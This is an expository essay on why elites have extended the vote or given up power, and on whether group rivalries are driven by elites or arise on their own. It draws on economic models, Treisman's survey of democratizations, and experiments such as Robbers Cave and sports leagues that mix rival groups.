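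*Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?* (Lizzeri and Persico, 2004) offers an explanation that doesn't require a threat. Suppose 100 citizens have $1 each, and only 50 of them can vote. For $100, the government could build a sewer system worth $3 to each citizen. One party promises the sewers. Its rival promises to tax everyone $1 and give slightly more than $3 to each of 33 voters. The rival wins by 33 votes to 17, and the other 67 citizens get nothing. If all 100 citizens can vote, the rival's promise wins only 33 votes, so both parties promise the sewers. The 33 favoured voters lose almost nothing from this change, and the other 17 original voters gain $3 each. None of the 50 know in advance who would get the money, so they all have reason to support extending the vote.

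In Lizzeri and Persico's fuller model, reform needs to benefit only a majority of the elite, and it becomes more attractive as public services become more valuable. Their theory therefore predicts that elites will extend the vote when these services are badly needed, and that public spending will then shift towards the services. Britain fits this quite well. Life expectancy in its large provincial cities was only 29 years in the 1830s, and cholera killed 32,000 people in 1831–32. Local government's share of public spending rose from 17% in 1790 to 41% in 1890, with much of the money going to sewers, clean water and paved roads. Of these theories, this one comes closest to describing an elite that gives up power voluntarily. But it depends on the rich needing the same services as the poor. Cholera spread from London's poor East End to its wealthy west, but an elite that could protect itself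 privately would have less reason to reform.

Lizzeri and Persico also point out that poor relief fell after 1832, from a peak of 2% of national income in 1820 to less than 1% for most of the rest of the century. The 1832 reform mainly gave the vote to the middle class, so this fall is limited evidence against the theory that the vote guarantees transfers to the poor. Direct taxes on the rich did rise after 1870, once many workers could vote. Lizzeri and Persico do not dispute that fear of unrest contributed to the reforms, and they present their explanation as a complement to the one based on the threat of revolution.

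Another objection is practical. European states generally had no means of collecting redistributive taxes before they extended the vote, according to research cited in Zissimos's *Dictatorship, Democratization, and Trade Policy*. Elites may have avoided creating a tax system that the poor could later use against them. In the worked example, a weak tax system makes promised payments less believable, but it also makes the vote less valuable. Democracy would not prevent a revolt unless the new government could soon collect at least 10 units a year. Zissimos suggests that trade taxes could redistribute income instead, since governments already knew how to collect them. A lower tariff on grain, for example, makes bread cheaper at the landowners' expense. In his account, British and Prussian elites used trade policy to put off sharing power.

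Ben Ansell and David Samuels argue in *Inequality and Democratization* (2014) that fear of the state, rather than fear of the poor, drove democratization. Merchants and industrialists had grown rich without gaining much say in government, and whoever controlled the state could seize their wealth, so they wanted representation to protect it. This theory predicts that democracy will follow the rise of a new wealthy class, that concentrated landownership will hold it back, and that the new governments will not necessarily redistribute much. *The Political Economy of Suffrage Reform* offers some support, arguing that the Whigs, the party behind the 1832 reform, mainly wanted to constrain the executive. If this is right, reform may do little more than give a second elite a share of power.

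Rulers may also share power because they need soldiers. The political scientists Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage argue that governments which conscripted millions of ordinary men came under pressure to tax the rich heavily, as a comparable sacrifice. With Massimiliano Onorato, they argued in 2014 that railways made mass armies possible by moving and supplying them, and that missiles and precision weapons later made such armies less useful. If they are right, concessions should cluster around mass wars and become rarer when armies need fewer people. Germany's full democratisation after its defeat in 1918 fits this explanation, but the threat of revolution explains it equally well. Sweden is harder to explain this way, because it stayed out of the First World War and still democratised in 1918, after an economic crisis and large workers' protests, with revolution under way in Russia and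 Germany.

These theories can all be partly true. Most of them depend on people outside the elite having something it needs or being able to hurt it, and advanced AI might change that.

### Blocking a technology that would enrich everyone

An elite that fears losing power may try to stop change that would strengthen its opponents. In *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2006) argue that rulers may block a technology that would make the whole country richer because it can also make them easier to replace. A ruler who was sure of staying in office could tax the gains, but one who has lost office cannot rely on his successors to compensate him.

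Suppose a ruler takes 60 units a year and has a 2% chance of losing power each year. With the same discount factor as before, his position is worth about 508 units. A free new technology would raise his income by half, to 90 units a year, but he should reject it if it would also raise his yearly chance of losing power above about 8.6%.

New technology can weaken a ruler by enriching his rivals, as industry enriched factory owners. It can also make unrest harder to predict. A ruler with 1,000 soldiers and two rebellious provinces can station 500 in each. If industrialisation means unrest could break out in any of ten provinces, he can station only 100 in each.

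Rulers are most likely to block technology when they are fairly secure but still afraid of losing power. A ruler with no serious opponents can adopt it safely. One who already has a 50% chance of losing power each year has little to protect, and in the example he would accept the technology unless it raised that chance above about 81%. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why industrialisation was so uneven. Britain's aristocracy was confident of keeping its political power, so it supported industry even though industry reduced the value of its land. The rulers of Russia and Austria-Hungary were less secure and made large profits from a semi-feudal countryside. The economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron wrote that officials in Austria-Hungary came to see railways as "carriers of the dreaded revolution". On a scale where Britain in 1900 is 100, industrial output per person in 1913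 was 115 in Britain, 85 in Germany, 32 in Austria-Hungary and 20 in Russia.

A much more productive technology would be harder to refuse. If it multiplied the ruler's income by 1,000, one year in office would bring him 60,000 units, far more than the 508 he could expect from blocking it. A ruler who wanted only money should adopt it even if he was certain to lose power a year later. But one who had little use for so much money, or who valued power for its own sake, might still refuse.

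Foreign rivals can also change a ruler's mind, because a country that falls behind may lose a war. Russia's rulers began to promote industry after their defeat in the Crimean War of 1853–56. As they had feared, the new factories brought unrest to the cities, and in 1905 the country had a revolution.

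## How often have ruling groups given up power by choice?

Theories of why rulers share power rest largely on a few well-known countries, above all Britain. In *Democracy by mistake*, Treisman (2020) compared several of these theories with every move towards democracy he could identify between 1800 and 2015. He concluded that deliberate choice may explain up to about a third of cases, and that in more than two thirds, rulers were trying to keep power and lost it partly through their own mistakes.

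### Counting democratizations

Scholars disagree about what counts as democratization, so Treisman used eight definitions. Some require a country's score on a democracy index to rise sharply, such as by six points within three years on a 21-point scale. Others require a country to cross a threshold, such as holding free elections in which at least half of all men can vote. Together the definitions produced 316 cases, but Treisman dropped 46 in which he could find no democratic reform, leaving 270. According to his *Online Appendix to “Democracy by mistake”* (Treisman, 2020), he dropped Chile in 1909 because it had crossed a threshold only because more men had learned to read.

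He summarized each case, drawing on more than 2,000 histories, memoirs, newspapers and other sources. He then rated how well each of five theories of deliberate choice fitted the case, and whether each of ten kinds of mistake had contributed. The ratings ran from "very probably no" to "very probably yes", and he counted only "probably yes" and "very probably yes" in his main results.

Treisman defines a mistake as choosing an option that offered worse prospects than another feasible one, given the true odds. A ruler who reasons perfectly from false reports can therefore still make a mistake. Losing a sensible gamble does not count as one, and neither does knowingly giving up power to avoid bloodshed.

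Greece in 1974 illustrates the method. Brigadier Dimitrios Ioannidis, who led the military government, backed a coup in Cyprus that provoked Turkey to invade the island. When he then ordered an attack on Turkey, his commanders refused because they thought the army was unfit for it. They forced him out and invited a civilian to form a government. None of the five theories fitted, but Treisman judged that a foreign policy failure and the quarrel with the army had very probably contributed to the end of military rule. He was unsure whether an earlier massacre of student protesters had also contributed, because it immediately brought the even harsher Ioannidis to power.

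On average across the eight definitions, 74% of democratizations followed at least one mistake. Another 23% were deliberate, and in the remaining 3% someone overthrew a ruler who had made no clear mistake. Many of the deliberate cases were not voluntary in the sense used here, because a ruler who chooses to reform when a foreign power insists on it is making a concession. Foreign occupation and international pressure were among the motives in the two thirds of deliberate cases that none of the five theories explained.

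In 29% of all cases, at least one theory fitted, including some cases in which the ruler had first made a mistake. A compromise between deadlocked groups, such as Colombia's in the late 1950s, fitted 16%. Three other theories, in which elites extend rights to prevent a revolution, to motivate citizens to fight, or to win votes for their own party, each fitted about 5%. Lizzeri and Persico's theory, in which elites want better public services, fitted only 2%. Treisman's test may have been too narrow, because he looked for reformers who wanted to reduce patronage or corruption, and someone who wanted sewers might not have mentioned either.

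The figure for preventing revolution is low, even though popular unrest preceded 75–84% of democratizations, because Acemoglu and Robinson's theory requires more than unrest. The protesters must have economic demands, the rulers must respond by giving them political rights, and those rights must make redistribution credible enough for the protests to subside. Often the protesters overthrew the government instead. In other cases their demands weren't economic, as in Armenia in 1997–98, where the dispute was over the territory of Nagorno-Karabakh. Poland's Communists even hoped that bringing the opposition into politics would win its support for painful price reforms. Only South Africa's 1994 settlement "very probably" fitted the whole theory.

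### The mistakes

The table gives the average share of democratizations to which each kind of mistake contributed. The shares add up to more than 74% because half of all cases involved at least two mistakes.

| Mistake | Share of cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Alienating the army or security forces | 26% | Alfredo Stroessner of Paraguay groomed a son whom fellow officers distrusted, and they ousted him |
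| Using violence that strengthens the opposition | 22% | The shooting of several students and a professor in Bangladesh in 1990 set off nationwide protests |
| Mishandling an election or referendum | 22% | Augusto Pinochet of Chile held a referendum that he was certain he would win |
| Failing badly in domestic policy | 18% | Haiti's Jean-Claude Duvalier televised his wife's lavish ball to a hungry country |
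| Failing badly in foreign policy | 17% | Argentina's Leopoldo Galtieri invaded the Falklands, assuming that Britain would not fight |
| Splitting civilian supporters | 15% | Juan Perón, also of Argentina, picked a fight with the Catholic bishops in 1955 |
| Refusing a timely concession | 13% | Louis-Philippe of France would not add even 50,000 voters in 1848, and a revolution removed him |
| Failing to suppress or watch opponents | 12% | Some leaders went on holiday while unrest spread |
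| Conceding too much | 10% | Mikhail Gorbachev meant to revive the Soviet Communist Party, but his reforms created conflicts he could not manage |
| Choosing a secret reformer or a weak defender | 8% | Francisco Franco of Spain named Juan Carlos as his successor |

Mistakes contributed to 59% of democratizations up to 1926 and 79% of those since 1963. The theories of deliberate choice fit best in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, where many of their examples come from.

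To check his judgements, Treisman asked a research assistant to recode 14 randomly chosen cases from the same sources, without seeing his results. They agreed in 12 cases on whether a mistake had contributed, but agreed less on which mistake. For example, they agreed in only seven cases on whether the ruler had needlessly alienated civilian supporters. The assistant found a major domestic policy failure in seven cases, while Treisman had found one in only two.

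He takes this as a sign that his own coding was cautious. It may also mean that anyone who checks a fallen ruler's record for ten kinds of mistake will usually find one. Many of the historians both coders read also knew the outcome, which can make a reasonable decision look foolish.

A larger problem is that Treisman studied only countries that democratized. Dictators who stay in power make mistakes too, and if three quarters of them had made equally serious ones, mistakes would do little to explain why other dictators fell. Treisman acknowledges this limit and makes no general causal claims. His evidence about what rulers intended is stronger than his evidence about what caused their fall. Even if we reject every mistake on his list, up to 49% of democratizations, under some definitions, came after someone had forced the ruler out.

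### Do threats produce concessions?

Other researchers have used statistics to test whether frightened elites share power. *Democratization under the threat of revolution* (2015), by the economists Aidt and Franck, examines the Swing riots, in which English farm labourers burned haystacks, smashed threshing machines and extorted money from farmers. Most of the riots happened between the general elections of 1830 and 1831, and the second election was in effect a referendum on what became the 1832 Reform Act. Aidt and Franck mapped 2,818 riots and counted those within 10 kilometres of each of England's 244 constituencies. They checked whether constituencies with more riots nearby elected more reformers, allowing for how each had voted before.

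Each additional riot near a constituency was associated with a rise of 0.47 percentage points in the share of its seats that reformers won. The average constituency had 9.4 riots nearby, which would account for about 4 of the 14 points by which the reformers' share rose. Using this method, however, Aidt and Franck attribute about half of the rise to the riots, and they attribute more using other methods.

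Riots might have broken out mainly where people already wanted reform. To rule this out, Aidt and Franck used the spread of the unrest along the roads from Sevenoaks in Kent, where it began. A town's walking distance from Sevenoaks affected how many riots it saw, but should not have affected its vote in any other way, after allowing for its links to London and other differences. This method gave a larger estimate, enough to explain the whole rise. The riots also did not predict the results of the 1830 election, and riots more than 50 kilometres away made no measurable difference.

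This is good evidence that fear changed votes, but weaker evidence that extending the vote makes a promise believable. The labourers who rioted did not receive the vote in 1832, so they gained no way to enforce a promise. The act raised the electorate from 2–3% of the English population to 4–6%, and most of the new voters were men of some property. Reform may still have prevented an alliance between middle-class radicals and the poor, which Acemoglu and Robinson's theory allows for.

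Members of parliament (MPs) seem to have reacted differently from voters. Aidt and Franck, in *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?* (2019), examined the March 1831 vote, in which the bill passed its second reading by 302 votes to 301. Petitions and peaceful campaigns influenced MPs more than violence did. Riots in towns had some effect, but riots in the countryside had none, perhaps because most MPs did not live in the places they represented. Self-interest also mattered, since MPs from counties that stood to gain seats were more likely to support the bill. Because the bill passed by a single vote, each of these influences could have decided the result.

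Aidt and Jensen (2014), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, studied suffrage reform across Europe between 1820 and 1938. A government's own policies may cause unrest at home, which makes it hard to separate cause from effect, so they looked at revolutions abroad, which could frighten a government that had done nothing to cause them. Across 12 Western European countries, one more revolution elsewhere in Europe was associated with an increase of nearly two percentage points in the share of men who could vote, and about 30 points in the long run. In a broader sample, it raised the odds of a suffrage reform by 75%. For instance, a country with a 4% chance of reform in a normal year would instead have a chance of about 7%.

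The result held when Aidt and Jensen allowed for changes common to all countries in the same year, such as the spread of new ideas. They calculate that unmeasured differences between countries would have to matter at least 2.5 times as much as the measured ones to account for the result. Their version of the model leaves out the choice between paying citizens and giving them the vote. They test whether elites respond to danger, but not whether elites choose the vote because nobody would believe a promise of money.

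A study of Russia comes closer to testing that. In 1864 Tsar Alexander II's government set up local assemblies called zemstvos and reserved some seats in each for peasants. Castañeda Dower, Finkel and colleagues (2016), in *Collective Action and Representation in Autocracies*, found that peasants received less representation in districts where unrest had been more frequent. The finding fits Acemoglu and Robinson's prediction that people who can often threaten a revolt may get payments instead of formal power.

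Records of unrest are incomplete, and other local conditions might have affected both unrest and representation. In a 2017 version of the study, Castañeda Dower and colleagues tried to correct for these problems by using differences in how common serfdom had once been. But how money was shared out in later years did not match the model's account of why formal power matters. The evidence therefore supports the model's prediction about seats more than its explanation for that prediction. Officials may also have had a simpler motive, since few governments want to give seats to the people most likely to rebel.

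These studies are compatible with Treisman's, because fear can make reform more likely on average even if many frightened rulers handle the danger badly and lose power. The statistical studies also include small extensions of the vote, which an elite can easily survive, while Treisman mostly counted larger changes. Elites thus seem fairly willing to give up a little power under pressure, but much less willing to give up control.

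### Three cases close to voluntary surrender

Frederick VII became absolute monarch of Denmark in January 1848, and Treisman names him as a ruler who consciously chose reform. The timing partly supports this. His father had been preparing a constitution, and Frederick announced plans for one within days of taking the throne, before revolution broke out in Paris in February. But his first plan was more cautious than the constitution he signed in 1849, which gave the vote to most men over 30 who had their own household.

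In March 1848, as revolution spread across central Europe, thousands of people marched to the palace of King Frederick VII of Denmark with a petition warning him not to drive the nation to desperate measures. He told them that he had already dismissed his ministers, and he agreed to become a constitutional monarch. Aidt and Jensen quote the political scientist Kurt Weyland, who calls this a "hasty concession" to avoid an explosion. If Frederick had refused, he would have risked an uprising in Copenhagen while he was losing control of the duchies of Schleswig and Holstein. He was probably willing to share some power, but fear helped determine how much he gave up and how soon.

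When the Spanish dictator Francisco Franco died in November 1975, most members of Spain's parliament, the Cortes, owed their seats to his regime. A year later the Cortes voted 425 to 59, with 13 abstentions, for a law replacing it with a parliament chosen mainly by universal suffrage. No revolution was imminent and the army was still largely loyal to Franco's memory, so the members could probably have stayed in power for some time.

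Refusing would still have been risky. Strikes had spread during 1976, and in March police had killed five workers in the city of Vitoria. The members would also have had to defy the new king, Juan Carlos, and Adolfo Suárez, the prime minister he had appointed. Supporting the law was relatively easy. It followed the procedures of Franco's own constitution, so members could vote for it without openly breaking their oaths, and many hoped for a career under the new system. Conservatives also obtained electoral rules that favoured thinly populated provinces. Not everyone knew how far reform would go. Suárez had led senior officers to believe that he would not legalise the Communist Party, but he legalised it in April 1977.

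Treisman classifies Spain as a democratization by mistake because Franco chose a successor, Juan Carlos, who did not want to preserve Franco's system. In Treisman's account, Juan Carlos wanted to save the monarchy and thought it needed modern political institutions. So the king chose the transition, even though it was a mistake from Franco's point of view. The 74% figure therefore includes some cases in which the people holding power at the end chose to share it, usually after inheriting it from someone who would have objected.

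The Kuomintang, or Nationalist Party, had governed Taiwan under martial law since 1949. In September 1986, its opponents illegally founded the Democratic Progressive Party. President Chiang Ching-kuo chose not to suppress it and ended martial law the following year. The Nationalists won the first full parliamentary election in 1992 and the first direct presidential election in 1996. They held the presidency until they lost the 2000 election.

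The political scientists Dan Slater and Joseph Wong argued in 2013 that a party like this concedes while it is still strong. It has an economic record to campaign on, a large organisation and plenty of money, so it expects to win fair elections. But it also sees signs that its best years are over. In Taiwan these included a growing opposition and the loss of formal recognition by the United States in 1979. Such a party can write the rules and take the credit if it reforms early, but may lose everything if it waits until it is weak.

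A simple calculation shows why timing matters. Suppose the party values each year in office equally, apart from the discount factor of 0.9 used earlier. If it refuses elections, it governs alone but each year risks an overthrow that would exclude it from power for good. If it allows elections, it expects to govern for only a share of future years.

| Yearly risk of overthrow without elections | Share of future years the party must expect to govern for elections to pay |
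|---|---|
| 1% | 92% |
| 5% | 69% |
| 10% | 53% |

A dominant party with a 1% risk has little reason to hold elections. A party with a 10% risk would accept governing about half the time, but by then it may be too unpopular to expect even that. Elections are most attractive between these levels of risk, when the party can already see the danger but is still popular.

If Slater and Wong are right, the Nationalists gave up their monopoly on power because they expected to keep most of their power. Treisman lists Chiang's successor, Lee Teng-hui, among leaders whose colleagues came to see them as traitors, and notes that the party later expelled him. This is weak evidence that the Nationalists regretted holding elections, because they expelled Lee in 2001, after he had backed a rival party. The Nationalists sacrificed more by accepting defeat in 2000 than by reforming in the 1980s, but by 2000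 refusing to leave office would have been much more dangerous than in 1986.

### Power within a single state

All three countries extended political rights without ending their rivalries with others. Denmark was at war over Schleswig and Holstein within weeks of the king's concession, and many of the liberals who had demanded a constitution also demanded Schleswig. Taiwan became a democracy while its army kept preparing for an attack from mainland China. Elites have sometimes given up other structures that divide people. Japanese lords handed over their domains, slave owners accepted compensation for emancipation, and European states pooled some of their sovereignty. Treisman's count covers none of these cases, and its percentages don't measure how often rival states disarm or owners share what they own.

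The rulers in his study also depended on other people to stay in power. Ioannidis could not attack Turkey unless his commanders obeyed, and Louis-Philippe lost Paris when much of his National Guard would not defend him. Spain's strikers could stop production. The most common mistake was alienating the army or security forces, which endangers only rulers who need soldiers and police.

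## Do elites keep people divided, or would people divide anyway?

Anyone who hopes that elites will dismantle the structures that divide people assumes that elites maintain them, and that people would get along better if elites stopped. Rulers do exploit divisions to stay in power, and sometimes deepen them, but people also form rival groups with very little encouragement. Denmark's king, for example, did not have to persuade his subjects to go to war over Schleswig.

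### Buying one group's loyalty

In *Kleptocracy and Divide-and-Rule* (2004), Acemoglu, Robinson and the economist Thierry Verdier ask how rulers who rob nearly everyone survive when their subjects could remove them by acting together. They argue that such a ruler keeps two groups from uniting by offering to reward whichever one stays loyal, at the other's expense.

Suppose two groups each produce 100 units a year, and the ruler takes 10 from each. If group A calls for his removal, he seizes all of A's output that year, gives it to group B, and excuses B from tax. Staying loyal would leave B with 100 more units this year than joining A would. Joining A would save B 10 units a year from next year on, which is worth 90 units today at the discount factor of 0.9 used earlier. B therefore stays loyal. A expects this and never calls for his removal, so the ruler keeps taxing both groups without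 having to bribe either. He could take up to about 11 units from each before the threat stopped working.

A could try to outbid the ruler by promising B part of its own future income. But once the ruler was gone, nothing would make A keep its promise. The same commitment problem prevents bargains between rulers and citizens.

Groups that care less about the future are easier to exploit. If they valued next year's units at only 0.7 of this year's, the ruler could take about 43 units from each. Outside money also helps him. If a foreign government paid him 100 units a year while he held office, he could double the bribe and take 22 units from each group instead of 11. So Acemoglu, Robinson and Verdier expect this kind of rule where rulers receive a lot of aid or mineral income and the rest of the economy is poor.

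The source of the money matters, though, because the aid in the example stops when the ruler falls. If his extra 100 units came from a mine that the two groups could take over and share, each would gain 50 units a year by removing him, and he could not buy B's loyalty for a single year even if he taxed neither group. AI-run factories might resemble either the aid or the mine, depending on whether the people who captured them could still use them. As in the earlier bargains, abundance alone does not change the outcome, and the ruler could still take 11% from each group.

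Mobutu Sese Seko, who ruled Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) from 1965 to 1997, is one of the rulers the three economists had in mind. In 1991 the main opposition parties formed an alliance against him, which split when he made one of its leaders, Nguza Karl-i-Bond, prime minister. Nguza's followers in the mining province of Katanga then drove out hundreds of thousands of people whose families came from Kasai, the home region of his rival Étienne Tshisekedi. Mobutu benefited from the quarrel but did not start it. Many Kasaians had come to Katanga for mining jobs under Belgian rule, and local people had resented them for decades.

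### Chewas and Tumbukas

In the model, the two groups exist from the start. Real populations could divide by language, region, religion or occupation, but most of these differences never matter in politics. In a 2004 article, the political scientist Daniel Posner looked for the reason by studying the Chewas and the Tumbukas, two peoples who live on both sides of the border between Malawi and Zambia. British administrators had drawn the border for their own convenience, without regard to who lived there.

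Posner studied four villages near the border between Malawi and Zambia, one Chewa and one Tumbuka in each country. Villagers in both countries described much the same cultural differences between the two peoples, such as different dances and marriage customs. But villagers in Malawi were much less willing to marry someone from the other group or vote for a presidential candidate from it. In Zambia, Chewas and Tumbukas generally saw each other as political allies.

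He attributes the contrast to the size of the groups. In Malawi, both are large enough for a politician to build a national following on either one. In Zambia, each makes up less than a tenth of the population, so a politician who appealed only to Chewas would lose. Zambian politicians grouped the two peoples together as easterners and competed against leaders from other regions.

Another possible explanation is that Malawi's villagers were reacting to the favouritism of their first president, Hastings Banda, a Chewa who in 1968 made his people's language the national one at the expense of Tumbuka. That favouritism still fits Posner's argument fairly well, because a Zambian president would have gained little by favouring such a small group. Evidence from four villages is too limited to determine how much each explanation matters, but it shows that two peoples can keep all their cultural differences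 and have no political quarrel.

Politicians may also revive an identity that had lost importance. The political scientist Amanda Robinson describes a revival of Lhomwe culture in Malawi, led by an association founded in 2008 with strong ties to the Democratic Progressive Party, itself founded in 2005. Many scholars and Malawians think its purpose was to win Lhomwe votes. Robinson finds this puzzling because, in most theories, people support politicians from their own group in the expectation of material benefits. A party would seem to have little need for a cultural revival if voters wanted only jobs and roads, so it may also have been offering them pride in their group.

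Zambia's politicians ignored the division between Chewas and Tumbukas because a different division was more useful to them, so the absence of one rivalry does not show that leaders aren't using another. If leaders gain by mobilising some group, ending one division may only lead them to look for the next.

### Scarce prizes or mere membership

The psychologist Muzafer Sherif thought groups become hostile when they compete for something that only one of them can have. In 1954 his team ran a summer camp for 22 boys, aged 11 and 12, at Robbers Cave State Park in Oklahoma. According to Simply Psychology's *Robbers Cave Experiment*, the boys were white, middle-class and Protestant, had never met, and had no history of behavioural problems. Sherif chose them so that nobody could blame the results on differences in background or on a few troublemakers.

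*Intergroup Conflict and Cooperation* (Sherif, Harvey and colleagues, 1961) reports that the boys lived for about a week in two separate groups, which named themselves the Eagles and the Rattlers. The staff then announced a tournament of baseball, tug-of-war and other contests. Each boy on the winning side would get a medal and a pocketknife, and the losers would get nothing. Within days the groups had burned each other's flags and raided each other's cabins. Shared meals and films did not reduce the hostility. The groups became friendlier only after the staff gave them problems they had to solve together, such as a blocked water supply and a truck that would not start. By the end most of the boys wanted to go home on the same bus.

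If Sherif was right, abundance should reduce hostility by leaving fewer things worth fighting over. But the boys' prizes were scarce only because the staff had decided that losers would get nothing. The staff could have bought eleven more knives for a few dollars, and a richer camp could have kept the same rule.

Behavioral Scientist's *Journey to Robbers Cave* lists two earlier camps from Sherif's archives, which he ran in Connecticut in 1949 and at Middle Grove, New York, in 1953. The 1953 camp counted against his theory. When the staff secretly made trouble between the Panthers and the Pythons, the boys looked for innocent explanations. They blamed missing clothes on a laundry mix-up, and the Pythons swore on a Bible that they had not cut down the Panthers' flag. The boys eventually worked out that the adults were manipulating them.

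*The Psychologist* reports that one boy asked about the microphones hanging in the mess hall, and that a rumour spread that the camp was an experiment in which the boys were expected to fight. Both teams accused the staff of favouritism, and the experimenters were in fact keeping the scores close to raise the tension. Sherif later wrote this study off as a failure, so the famous result comes from a different camp, where the experiment worked.

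One possible reason for the difference is that the boys in the 1953 camp had made friends before the staff separated them, whereas the Eagles and Rattlers met as opponents. But the boys in the 1949 camp had also made friends first, and their teams still fought. Three camps are too few to establish how often such a contest would lead to real hostility.

The psychologist Frances Cherry reads the camps as studies of power. As PsyBlog summarises her view, the experimenters were a powerful group with an interest in making two weaker groups fight, and in 1953 the weaker groups turned against the experimenters. On this reading, Robbers Cave is at least as much evidence that elites cause division as that scarcity does.

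Other experiments produced favouritism without any contest. Tajfel and Turner (1979) note that in Sherif's studies the camp authorities had officially arranged the conflict, it dominated the boys' lives, and one side had to lose. They argue that such conditions are often enough to make people favour their own group, but are not necessary.

Their evidence came largely from minimal group experiments, which Henri Tajfel and three colleagues reported in *Social categorization and intergroup behaviour* (1971). The experimenters assigned teenage boys in Bristol to two groups at random, but told them that the groups were based on a trivial judgement, such as which of two abstract painters they preferred. The boys did not know who else was in their group. Each then divided points worth small sums of money between two other anonymous boys, and could give nothing to himself.

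One set of choices ranged from 7 points for a member of the boy's own group and 1 for a member of the other, through 13 for each, to 19 for his own group's member and 25 for the other's. The last option gave his own group the most points and also produced the largest combined total. The boys cared about their own group's gains, but the clearest influence on their choices was the wish to keep it as far ahead as possible, even if it then received less. The combined total had no significant influence.

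Tajfel and Turner's explanation is that people draw part of their self-image from the groups they belong to, so they want those groups to compare well with others. If so, rank between groups is a positional good, and abundance cannot supply more of it. A boy who preferred 7 points for his own group and 1 for the other over 19 and 25 would presumably choose the same way if every point were worth a thousand times as much.

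More than twenty experiments of this type have found similar favouritism. But the boys had almost nothing except group membership to base their choices on, and some may have guessed what the experimenters expected, which a later study could not entirely rule out. Favouring one's own group also doesn't imply wanting to hurt the other. In 1992 the psychologist Amélie Mummendey and her colleagues asked people to divide unpleasant noise between groups instead of money, and the favouritism largely disappeared. Membership alone seems to produce a mild preference that leaders, competition or fear can turn into something worse.

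### Does prosperity soften rivalry?

People who grew up during economic growth might be slower to see another group's success as their own loss. In *Zero-Sum Thinking and the Roots of US Political Differences*, Chinoy, Nunn and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 20,400 US residents in seven waves between October 2020 and July 2023. They asked how far people agreed with four statements about ethnic groups, citizens and non-citizens, trading countries, and income classes. One statement was that when one ethnic group gains wealth, other groups usually lose out. They combined the answers into an index from 0 (least zero-sum) to 1 (most zero-sum), and the average was about 0.51.

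People whose families had risen were less zero-sum in their thinking. The survey asked respondents to place their own household and their parents' on a five-step scale of income relative to other families. Each step a respondent had climbed above their parents was associated with a zero-sum index 0.022 lower, about a tenth of a standard deviation. Falling had no clear effect. This result gives little reason to hope that abundance would reduce zero-sum thinking, because the scale measures rank, and AI could not raise every family's rank even if it made them all richer.

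A second test, closer to the question, uses the World Values Survey. The survey asks people in many countries to place themselves between the view that people can only get rich at the expense of others and the view that wealth can grow so there is enough for everyone. Chinoy and colleagues compared 91,029 respondents' answers with their country's economic growth per head during their first 20 years, adjusting for age, year of birth, and differences between countries and survey waves. People who grew up during faster growth leaned less toward the first, zero-sum view. The slope was −0.372 with a standard error of 0.099, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

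The effect is small, though. Growing five percentage points faster every year for 20 years, which would be an economic miracle, is associated with a fall of less than 0.02 on the scale from 0 to 1. Drexler's thousandfold expansion would require growth of about 41% a year if it took 20 years. If the same slope held, people raised during it would score about 0.15 lower than people raised with no growth, and many would still see the world as a contest. The slope may not hold, since no country has ever grown nearly that fast for 20 years. The survey also measured beliefs about wealth in general, and people can believe that wealth grows and still hate their neighbours.

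Less zero-sum thinking might not make people share more, either. In the American survey, people who thought in more zero-sum terms wanted tighter immigration rules, but they also supported redistribution, universal health care and affirmative action more strongly. The link with redistribution was stronger among households earning over $100,000 than among those earning under $25,000. A rich person who thinks wealth comes at others' expense has a reason to give some back, while one who thinks it benefits everybody may see no need. If prosperity reduces zero-sum thinking, it could therefore make people more welcoming towards outsiders but less interested in taxing the owners of AI.

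In the same survey, the quarter of Democrats with the most zero-sum views were disproportionately likely to have voted for Donald Trump in 2016. Chinoy and colleagues note that Trump often described groups, such as immigrants and people born in the US, as opponents. This suggests that he gained votes by appealing to beliefs voters already held.

### Playing on the same team

If people's outlook changes only slowly with wealth, an elite might try to change it by bringing groups together. The psychologist Gordon Allport argued in 1954 that contact reduces prejudice under the right conditions, including a common goal. Economists and political scientists have since tested this with sport in places with serious divisions.

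Matt Lowe organised cricket leagues in rural India, where people of different castes often live apart. According to the American Economic Association, cricket suited the study because it is popular across castes and because players cooperate with teammates and compete against opponents. Lowe randomly assigned 800 men to play in eight month-long leagues and compared them with 461 men from the same villages who did not play. Some teams were drawn from a single caste group and others were mixed. He also chose each team's opponents at random.

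In *Types of Contact* (2021), Lowe reports that men who had cricket teammates from other castes made more friends across caste lines and favoured their own caste less. In an earlier summary in the AEA RCT Registry, a register of economists' randomised trials, he put the fall in favouritism at 33% when players voted on who should receive cricket rewards. Men on mixed teams also picked better teammates for a later match, because they were more willing to choose skilled players from other castes, and they earned more in a trading exercise with real money. Playing against men from other castes had no such benefit and generally reduced friendly contact between castes.

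The result supports Sherif's point with better evidence. Contact between groups is not enough by itself, and it can do harm if they meet as rivals. Whoever assigned the men to teams decided whether they met as teammates or rivals. An elite makes the same kind of decision when it chooses whether two communities share a school or compete for places in it.

Salma Mousa ran a harder test in northern Iraq, among Christians whom ISIS had driven from their homes. Many of them distrusted Muslims in general. J-PAL, a research centre for randomised trials, reports that her researchers recruited 42 Christian football teams for a two-month league. They randomly assigned extra Christian players to some teams and Muslim players to others.

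Mousa found in *Building social cohesion between Christians and Muslims through soccer in post-ISIS Iraq* that the Christians with Muslim teammates changed how they behaved around football. They were more likely to vote for a Muslim from another team to win a sportsmanship award, to register for a mixed team the next season, and to be training with Muslims six months later. *Creating Coexistence*, an earlier version of the work, put these increases at 16, 12 and 34 percentage points, though the evidence for the 12-point rise was weaker.

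Much less changed away from the pitch. Having Muslim teammates for two months did not make the Christians substantially more likely to visit a restaurant in Mosul, a mainly Muslim city, or to attend a mixed social event. Innovations for Poverty Action's *New Study* adds that their greater tolerance of Muslims in the league did not extend to Muslims in the wider community. A player may come to trust his own teammates without changing his opinion of Muslims as a whole. He may also have had sound reasons to stay away from Mosul, since he could not know whether he would be safe from militias there.

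### What a decision can end

The boys at Robbers Cave would have had nothing to compete for if the staff had given everyone a knife. Some divisions between adults have a similar cause. A government can stop reserving jobs for one ethnic group, let everyone vote, or use a minority's language in schools. A ruler who keeps one group's loyalty by favoring it over another can stop. Few rulers try this because they might lose office, but they would not first have to change anyone's mind.

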